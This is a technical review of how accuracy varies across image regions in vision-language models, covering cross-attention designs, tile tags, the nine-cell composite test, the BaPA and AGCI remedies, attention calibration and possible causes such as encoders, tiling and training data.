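This weakness isn't inherent to cross-attention, however. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports DocVQA scores for Llama 3-V, Meta's earlier cross-attention models. The 70B version scored 92.2, about the same as NVLM-D, and even the 8B version scored 84.4, slightly above the 72B NVLM-X. Meta got these scores with the language model frozen, even though freezing the language model in NVLM-X lowered its score from 82.9 to 76.4.

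Meta trained the image encoder, whereas Nvidia froze theirs. Llama 3.2 Vision also has one feature per 14 by 14 pixels, while NVLM has one per 28 by 28. NVLM-D performs well with the same compressed features as NVLM-X, but every layer of its language model can process them further. NVLM-X uses them in only ten places, as the connector outputs them. Finer features and a trained encoder may therefore matter more for cross-attention, though differences in training data could explain much of the gap between Llama 3-V and NVLM-X.

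### Tile tags

NVLM's encoder processes each tile separately, so if the same small word appears in the top left corner of two otherwise identical tiles, it has the same features in both. Without position encoding in the cross-attention, the word's tile could then only be identified from the small copy of the whole image.

Dai and colleagues deal with this by adding a numbered tag for each tile to the text. In NVLM-D, the tag comes before the tile's image tokens. In NVLM-X, the text sequence includes the tags but no image tokens, and each tag can attend only to the features of its own tile. The next table shows the effect of the tags in the 34B models.

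| Benchmark | NVLM-D, no tags | NVLM-D, tags | NVLM-X, no tags | NVLM-X, tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 50.0 | 52.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 |
| TextVQA | 78.4 | 79.9 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| ChartQA | 76.1 | 81.1 | 73.2 | 79.2 |
| DocVQA | 80.2 | 87.4 | 75.4 | 80.9 |
| OCRBench | 728 | 806 | 682 | 744 |

The tags raised DocVQA by 7.2 points in NVLM-D and 5.5 in NVLM-X. NVLM-D already gets the order of the tiles from the sequence, so the tags should have helped NVLM-X much more if they only supplied missing information about order. Marking where each tile begins seems to help even when the order is known. Giving the row and column of each tile wasn't necessary, since tags with grid coordinates scored 86.7 on DocVQA in NVLM-D, slightly below the 87.4 of tags with plain numbers.

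Tags also bring back a little of the order that cross-attention removes. In NVLM-X, the first tile's tag is the farthest from the question, and the causal mask prevents it from attending to later tags. Information about a tile that reaches the question through its tag is therefore subject to the usual order effects. These should be small, because the tags take up a short stretch of text instead of hundreds of positions, and the question can attend to the image more directly through cross-attention.

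### Image tokens that attend only to themselves

A decoder-only model can imitate part of this design with a different attention mask. *DeepSpeed-VisualChat* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the image tokens in the text sequence but lets each one attend only to itself. Yao, Wu and colleagues reason that the encoder has already mixed the patches, so further mixing is unnecessary. Patch 1 and patch 576 then have equal context inside the language model, without the extra layers that cross-attention needs.

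They also calculate attention to text and attention to the image separately. For a text token $i$, the attention output is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \in T_i} \beta_{i,j} v_j + \sum_{n \in I_i} \gamma_{i,n} v_n, \qquad \sum_{j \in T_i} \beta_{i,j} = \sum_{n \in I_i} \gamma_{i,n} = 1,$$

where $T_i$ contains the text tokens up to and including $i$, and $I_i$ contains the image tokens before it. The image always gets a total weight of 1, however much text there is, so nearby words can't draw attention away from it.

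Patches still compete with one another for attention. The change affects only how the model calculates attention, so the RoPE positions presumably stay the same, and the last patch is still closer to the question than the first. The design therefore equalises the patches' context but not their distance from the question. This would make it useful for testing how distance lowers accuracy. The separate weights should help if text takes attention from the whole image, but not if nearer patches take it from farther ones.

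Yao and colleagues support this mask with example answers and ran no systematic benchmark tests. They trained versions of a model based on LLaMA-2-7B with an ordinary causal mask, with added cross-attention and with their own mask, and judged that the causal version made slightly more errors. In one example, the version with added cross-attention described a squirrel as standing next to a tree that wasn't there, while the version with their mask didn't mention a tree. The earlier experiments by Kim and colleagues give some reason for caution, since removing patch-to-patch attention lowered accuracy in their models.

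### Accuracy by region

The formula for $c(y)$ shows that raster order can't affect a cross-attention layer, but it doesn't show that accuracy is even across the image. The published scores for Flamingo, Llama 3-V and NVLM don't show this either, because they are averages over whole benchmarks. None of the NVLM benchmarks measures hallucination, so there is no comparison of false alarms between the three NVLM versions. *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Chaudhary, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied the order in which models describe pictures, but included no model known to have a Flamingo-type design.

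The encoder and the training data could still produce an accuracy gap between image regions. Flamingo and BLIP-2 were both trained on randomly mirrored images, but mirroring can only even out differences between left and right.

Repeating the paste experiment on Llama 3.2 Vision would be useful because its cross-attention layers have no order effects among patches, so any regional gap would have to come from the encoder, the training data or preferences that the cross-attention layers learned from them. The map would show roughly how large a gap can be when neither context inside the language model nor distance contributes.

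Running the same test on NVLM-D and NVLM-X would show how much the text sequence adds, since both use the same frozen encoder. A smaller starting point is *ViCA* (2026), which adapts LLaVA-1.5 so that text tokens attend to the image in only 8 of Vicuna-7B's 32 layers. It is closely related to the model type in the original paste experiment, so the two accuracy maps would be easier to compare if the test leaves out ViCA's optional step of discarding image tokens, which could itself favor some regions.

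## The same test across released models, and the causes left over

Almost none of the designs so far come with a map of accuracy by image region before and after the change. Tests on released models can partly make up for this, because the models differ in mask, position scheme and connector. They also differ in encoder, training data and size, so comparing two of them rarely shows which feature matters. A model that lacks the suspected cause but still has the weakness is more informative.

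### One picture in nine cells

Zhu, Bai and colleagues ran the largest such test in *From Bias to Balance* (2025). In February 2026 they revised the paper as *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, adding more models and changing the explanation and the remedy.

They took 10,000 pictures from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. They placed each picture in a three by three composite with eight randomly chosen others, and made nine versions so that that picture appeared once in every cell. The model's task was to determine whether any picture in the composite matched the caption. The next table shows the results for the five models in the first version of the paper.

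| Model | Best cell | Worst cell | Range | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 77.62% | 55.20% | 22.42 points | 54.90 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 7B | 77.75% | 65.87% | 11.88 points | 16.79 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.11% | 77.60% | 7.51 points | 8.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.15% | 80.00% | 4.15 points | 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82.58% | 81.00% | 1.58 points | 0.28 |

The revision adds Qwen3-VL-8B, with a range of 8.27 points, InternVL3, with 5.17, and Gemma3n, with 4.87. (The variances in the table divide by eight rather than nine, unlike the formula given earlier.)

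Each cell has 10,000 answers, so its standard error is 0.4 to 0.5 points. If the cells were independent, chance alone would produce a range of 1.1 to 1.4 points. Most of the gaps are far larger, but the range for Qwen2.5-VL-32B is only slightly larger, so its accuracy barely depends on the cell.

The two Qwen2.5-VL models both use the original MRoPE and a causal mask, yet the smaller model's range is more than twice the larger one's, so the position encoding alone doesn't determine the size of the gap. Qwen3-VL-8B's range is about twice that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but this comparison is less clear because the models differ in several ways. Qwen3-VL uses interleaved MRoPE, which gives location more influence on text-to-patch attention, and it also has a different encoder and different training data.

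### Rows, columns and the case against decay

The ranges don't show where each model is weak. Zhu and colleagues number the cells from 0 to 8, and if the numbering follows reading order, we can average the cells' figures by row and column.

| Model | Top | Middle row | Bottom | Left | Middle column | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 72.5 | 63.6 | 58.7 | 60.9 | 70.4 | 63.5 |
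| LLaVA-v1.6 7B | 75.0 | 68.4 | 69.0 | 70.9 | 72.0 | 69.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.6 | 82.8 | 81.6 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.2 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82.2 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 82.4 | 81.7 | 81.7 |

LLaVA-NeXT was most accurate in the top row, which is farthest from the question, and least accurate in the bottom row, which is closest. RoPE's long-term decay would produce the opposite order. Xing and colleagues found that opposite order in their paste experiment, where the raster model did worst near the top. Rizzoli and colleagues also found that the larger LLaVA-NeXT 13B was weakest in the top corners when it had to name shapes. So models of the same general design can have opposite accuracy gradients, depending on the task or the language model.

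Zhu and colleagues are therefore right that decay doesn't explain their results. But their own explanation changed from unequal position numbers in the first version to the causal mask in the revision.

Neither distance nor a lack of context easily explains the LLaVA-NeXT result, because both should make the top of the image the weakest part. The greater influence of early tokens under a causal mask could still explain it, but not as a general rule, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B also has a causal mask and is weakest at the top.

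In the revision, Zhu and colleagues also tested the decay explanation by giving Qwen2.5-VL the composites at several resolutions. Higher resolutions produce more image tokens and longer distances, but the pattern stayed largely the same, and the cells far from the text did worse at low resolution than at high.

This would be strong evidence in a model with one-dimensional RoPE, but it is weaker evidence in Qwen2.5-VL, where the row and column pairs rotate so slowly that distance within an image should hardly matter at any ordinary resolution. Low resolution also makes the small pictures harder to recognise, which can widen a gap unrelated to distance.

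The evidence that the causal mask contributes to accuracy gaps is better for prompts with several images. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* describes two replacements for the causal mask between images. One prevented the images from attending to each other, and the other let them attend in both directions. Both made accuracy more even across image positions. Both also give every image the same amount of context from the others, which suggests that the harm comes more from unequal context than from too little of it. These experiments concern the order of whole images, so they don't show that a different mask would even out accuracy across the regions of a single image.

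### A test with only one right answer

Every composite contains the matching picture, so the right answer is always yes, and "accuracy" is how often the model answers yes. As in the paste experiment, differences between cells could come from recognition or from the model's threshold for answering yes.

This makes it hard to judge the first version's remedy, *balanced position assignment* (BaPA). BaPA gives all image tokens the position number of the first one, so every patch is the same distance from a given text token. Zhu and colleagues applied it to the finished models without any further training.

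| Model | Average "yes", original | Average "yes", BaPA | Variance, original | Variance, BaPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 65.0% | 96.4% | 54.90 | 0.02 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 7B | 70.8% | 93.8% | 16.79 | 9.97 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82.0% | 92.1% | 8.75 | 1.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.5% | 81.3% | 1.74 | 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82.0% | 82.5% | 0.28 | 0.80 |

(The 9.97 for LLaVA-v1.6 is probably a misprint carried into a calculation. It follows from a cell listed as 84.47%, whereas the average of 93.8% requires 94.47% in that cell. With 94.47%, the variance would be about 0.6.)

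With BaPA, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy rises by 31 points and is the same in every cell. This could mean that the model has become better at recognising pictures everywhere, or only that it answers yes much more often. Adding composites without the matching picture would distinguish the two, because a model that only answers yes more often would also answer yes to most of those.

BaPA gives patches no position relative to each other. Grounding collapsed when Liu and colleagues made the same change to released Qwen3-VL models, so there is reason to doubt that BaPA made another finished model recognise pictures almost perfectly.

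BaPA barely changed the two Qwen2.5-VL models and slightly increased their variance, as expected if text-to-patch distance hardly matters with the original MRoPE. This result also means the small gap in the 7B model has some other cause.

### The revised remedy

The revision replaces BaPA with AGCI, which mixes a summary of the whole image into every image token. If $\tilde v_i$ is an image token and $\tilde g$ the summary, the new token is

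$$\tilde v_i' = \phi_i(\tilde v_i, \tilde g),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the mixing function for token $i$. Even the first patch then carries some information about the rest of the image into the language model, whatever the mask allows. This is a sensible remedy if patches lack context, though the encoder has already mixed information across the image once.

Zhu and colleagues prove that if the old token can be recovered from the new token and the summary, the two together are at least as informative about the prediction as the old token. The same is true of almost any reversible change, including useless ones, and it doesn't imply that accuracy becomes more equal across regions.

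The experiments leave the same doubt. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 10,000 examples from LLaVA's training data to adapt them to AGCI, but the revision's text and tables don't include a model given the same fine-tuning without AGCI. Extra training on questions and answers can easily change how readily a model says yes. The revision also gives one average as 87.44, but the nine figures in its row average 78.44, presumably because two digits were swapped.

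POPE includes questions about absent objects, so its results show whether AGCI changed the models' thresholds for answering "yes". The next table gives hit rates and false-alarm rates derived from the published accuracies and F1 scores. Each cell lists the rate without AGCI first, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3n | 87.9 / 88.3 | 78.8 / 80.1 | 3.1 / 3.6 |
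| InternVL3 | 87.9 / 88.1 | 79.6 / 80.5 | 3.8 / 4.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 88.9 / 89.3 | 83.0 / 84.4 | 5.3 / 5.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.5 / 87.0 | 87.4 / 86.7 | 18.4 / 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.9 / 91.0 | 90.7 / 87.9 | 9.0 / 6.0 |

The first three models answered yes slightly more often, for both present and absent objects, and their accuracy changed by less than the standard error of about 0.5 points. The two Qwen models answered yes less often. Only Qwen3-VL-8B became clearly more accurate, because it gave fewer false alarms, not because it missed fewer objects. AGCI and the fine-tuning therefore shifted the models' thresholds for answering yes in different directions, and a test in which yes is always correct can't distinguish such a shift from better recognition.

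### Did the encoder checks clear the encoder?

Zhu and colleagues argue from two checks that the image encoder isn't responsible. In the first, they divided each composite into 400 small regions, covered one region at a time and measured how much the model's answer changed. The answer depended mostly on the matching picture, wherever it was. But this check measures the whole model's output, so it doesn't isolate the encoder. It also used only 20 pictures per cell, too few to detect a difference of several points.

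For the second check, they pasted 1,000 pictures onto a white background in each of the nine positions. They compared the connector's output with the vectors for the caption's words, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was nearly the same in all nine positions.

This is more relevant, but cosine similarity is an insensitive measure. The picture covers only a ninth of the image, so if Zhu and colleagues averaged over all the image tokens, most of the average would come from the white background and would hardly change with the picture's position. The plain background also leaves out the competing pictures that make the composite test difficult.

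Fan and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the encoder. They grouped image features of the same object by similarity and found that the features changed substantially with the object's position and direction. This shows that features can change greatly even when their similarity to a caption stays stable. It doesn't prove that the encoder recognises objects less well in some places, because useful features should also encode where an object is.

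They also blame the connector. A linear probe for LLaVA-1.5 identified 44.2% of objects from the features before the connector and 3.2% after it. The probes in *From Drop-off to Recovery* lost only about one point at the same stage, so the discrepancy may come from the probe or the task. Neither study reports probe accuracy by region.

The Gemma 3 results are better evidence that something other than the mask and the position numbers affects accuracy across image regions. Google's model uses full attention among image tokens, yet it was about 6 points less accurate in the right column than in the left. BaPA then gave all of Gemma 3's image tokens the same position number. If the test used the model's usual mask, the patches had equal context and equal distance, so information about location could reach the language model only through the image features.

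With BaPA, Gemma 3 was still weaker in the right column, where it answered yes for 90.5% of pictures, compared with 92.7% on the left. The miss rate on the right was 1.3 times the rate on the left, down from 1.4 times before BaPA. The gap in percentage points shrank much more because all the scores are now close to the maximum. So in this model, full attention and equal positions together left most of the relative difference in place. The remaining difference has to come from the encoder, the connector or what the model learned from its training data.

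### Attention calibration

Other methods try to even out attention directly. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Attention Calibration*, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) first mapped how three models attend to a blank white image, where nothing should attract attention. LLaVA-1.5's attention increased from the top left to the bottom right, as Xing and colleagues had found. mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA-NeXT had irregular patterns, with strong attention to scattered places, so there is no obvious reason why reordering the patches to suit LLaVA-1.5 would help them.

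Their simplest correction divides the average attention on the blank image by the attention to each token:

$$W_i = \frac{\text{average}(\tilde A)}{\tilde A_i}, \qquad A_i' = W_i A_i ,$$

where $\tilde A_i$ is the attention to token $i$ on the blank image and $A_i$ the attention on a real one. Suppose four image tokens get 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 on the blank image. The average is 0.2, so the multipliers are 2, 2, 1 and 0.5. If the tokens get 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 on a real image, the corrected values are 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The last token loses influence because the model attends to that place whatever it shows.

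The second method trains a small module to make the adjustment. Zhu, Tao and colleagues cut objects out of 100 COCO images, pasted them onto white backgrounds in different places and asked about both present and absent objects. Training also rewarded the model for representing the same object similarly wherever it was. Of all the settings they tried, the module performed worst without that reward. The AGCI experiments lack this kind of control.

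With the module, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's hardest set of absent objects rose from 79.7% to 84.1%. The published scores imply that the model became more reluctant to say yes, with its false-alarm rate falling from 31.3% to 17.8% and its hit rate from 90.7% to 86.1%. It therefore missed more objects, although one would expect fewer misses from a module trained to recognise an object anywhere. There are no results by region, so nobody knows whether the misses became more evenly spread across the image.

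Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, traced how much each image token contributed to the answer across all layers, not just its attention in one. When InstructBLIP described a black image, less than 10% of its image tokens accounted for more than half of the image's contribution, which they call a spatial bias. But InstructBLIP's resampler outputs 32 tokens, so 10% is about three, and none of the 32 represents a fixed place in the image. A strong preference for a few of these tokens therefore doesn't imply a preference for any region.

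The method smooths the attention and increases attention to the image when the model is unsure of the next word. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 55.2% to 39.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 55.6% to 37.4% for InstructBLIP. The descriptions became about a fifth shorter but still mentioned at least as many of the objects present. But making the attention almost uniform often damaged the text, so equal attention isn't a good goal in itself.

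### Why attention share is not accuracy

Attention maps and accuracy maps can differ because a text token receives a weighted sum of value vectors from the image, $\sum_n \alpha_n v_n$. A patch with a large weight $\alpha_n$ contributes little if its value vector $v_n$ is small or irrelevant to the question, while a patch with a modest weight can decide the answer. Changing a region's share of attention may therefore not improve recognition there.

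Two studies of hallucination suggest that more attention to an image region doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms about it. *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (Woo, Kim and colleagues) found that the few tokens with the most attention usually show the background or something else irrelevant to the question. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that real and invented objects received equally strong visual attention in the middle and late layers, so a model can attend strongly to the image while naming something that isn't there.

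Attention maps are useful for finding possible causes of an accuracy gap, such as attention that declines with distance, but they can't show that a design has closed the gap.

### Which side a model describes first

People may also mistake the order in which a model describes things for a measure of accuracy. Chaudhary and colleagues placed pictures of two objects side by side, in both orders, and asked for a description. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described the left picture first in 97 of 100 cases. AIN, a model fine-tuned for Arabic, did so equally often, even though Arabic is written from right to left.

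A model that describes the left side of an image first can still recognize both sides about equally well. Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost always starts on the left, but in the composite test it answered yes for 83.3% of matching pictures on the left and 82.8% on the right.

The 97% figure applies only to these two models. In a separate test, Chaudhary and colleagues asked seven models for descriptions in left-to-right and right-to-left order and compared their lengths. InternVL2-8B wrote 473 more characters on average from left to right, while the difference for GPT-5 Nano was 3. But on pairs of computer screenshots, GPT-5 Nano wrote 180 fewer characters from left to right. These are differences in total length, so they don't show how much a model wrote about either side or whether it was correct.

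Chaudhary and colleagues suspect the architecture, partly because Arabic training didn't change the order. They acknowledge that this argument is limited because AIN was fine-tuned from an existing model and may have kept its biases. Raster order also does little to explain a strong left preference. Every row of image tokens contains both pictures, so the left one comes only half a row earlier on average, and in Qwen2.5-VL the width pairs hardly rotate over that distance.

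The training text is a simpler explanation. Chaudhary and colleagues checked the instructions given to people who wrote image descriptions for two large datasets, PixMo and Visual Genome, and found no rule about starting on the left. But people may do so without being told, and a model would learn the habit from their descriptions. Counting which side the descriptions mention first would test this.

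### Centred photographs

If models train mostly on images with subjects near the middle of the frame, they should be more accurate there, even if their designs differ.

The evidence is mixed. Rizzoli and colleagues found that Molmo and LLaVA-NeXT 13B recognised an object's sheen better when the object was near the centre. For colour, the cells where Molmo and Qwen2-VL did better or worse were scattered across the scene. These two models were right about colour 98% and 99% of the time, so with 72 objects per cell, most of the scatter could be noise.

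Fan and colleagues found the opposite pattern in seven models. When the models had to identify which of eight directions an arrow pointed in, all of them did better when the arrow was away from the middle. The differences ranged from 1.0 point for VILA to 8.7 points for Llama 3.2 Vision. Object recognition was also better away from the middle, but most of those scores were only about 2%, too low to be strong evidence.

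Llama 3.2 Vision's cross-attention layers have no order effects among patches, yet on the arrow test the model was right 35.9% of the time away from the middle of the image and only 27.2% in the middle. This was the largest difference among the seven models. Avoiding the order effects of the text sequence evidently doesn't guarantee equal accuracy across the image.

Another table in the same paper gives Llama 3.2 Vision an average of 40.0% for arrows in varying positions, which is higher than its score in either region. The two tables must use different images or settings, so the gap may be real, but its size is uncertain.

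Fan and colleagues also tried to remove the gaps with more varied training data and saw only limited improvement. They conclude that the architecture causes the gaps. But they say they probably used too little data to cover all the variations, so the experiment doesn't rule out training data as a cause.

### Text layout

Zhang and colleagues suggested the layout of text in training images as one reason most models in their digit-reading study were weak on the right. Gemma 3 is also weak in the right column, but matching a picture to a caption usually requires no reading, so the cause could be broader than text, such as captions that concentrate on whatever is on the left. To test layout, one could train two copies of a model on the same generated pages, with the text mostly on the left in one set and mostly on the right in the other. If the weak side moved with the text, the cause would be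 the data rather than the decoder.

### Edges of the encoder's grid

One possible reason for the dip in the bottom row of the paste experiment is that an encoder may represent border patches less well because they have fewer neighbours. The nine-cell test is too coarse to detect such an effect. On a 24 by 24 grid, each cell is 8 by 8 patches. Only 15 of the 64 patches in a corner cell lie on the border, so the model can usually recognise the picture from the other 49. Zhu, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their grid may miss finer variation. The stable similarity scores in their second encoder check therefore do not rule out a weakness in the outermost row of patches.

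Adding a blank margin around each test image would help identify an edge effect. An object at the edge would keep its place relative to the rest of the picture but no longer touch the border of the encoder's grid. If accuracy near the old edge rose, the border was probably responsible for the errors there.

### Tile borders

When a model cuts an image into a two-by-two grid of tiles, an object in the middle is split into four pieces, while one in a corner stays whole. If the encoder processes each tile separately, the language model has to join the pieces.

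Tiling could explain why some models do worse in the middle of the image. The three models with the largest differences in the arrow test, Llama 3.2 Vision, InternVL and Ovis, all come from families that use tiles. But LLaVA-1.6 also uses them and had a difference of only 2.1 points, and the test images may not have been large enough for the models to divide into tiles.

The composites allow a rough check of whether splitting a picture between tiles lowers accuracy. If LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-v1.6 cut the composites into two by two tiles, as they normally do with large square images, the borders split the five pictures in the middle row and middle column and leave the four corner pictures whole. Neither model was less accurate on the split pictures. LLaVA-NeXT was correct on 63.0% of the whole pictures and 66.5% of the split ones, and LLaVA-v1.6 on 70.5% and 71.1%.

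These models also receive a small copy of the whole image, in which no picture is split. That copy may be detailed enough to match a picture to a caption but too coarse for small text or a small arrow. A better test would keep a small object in the same place and move the tile borders by adding blank space on one side of the image. If accuracy dropped whenever a border crossed the object, tiling would be the cause, and it would affect a model with full attention or two-dimensional rotary encodings just as much as one without them.
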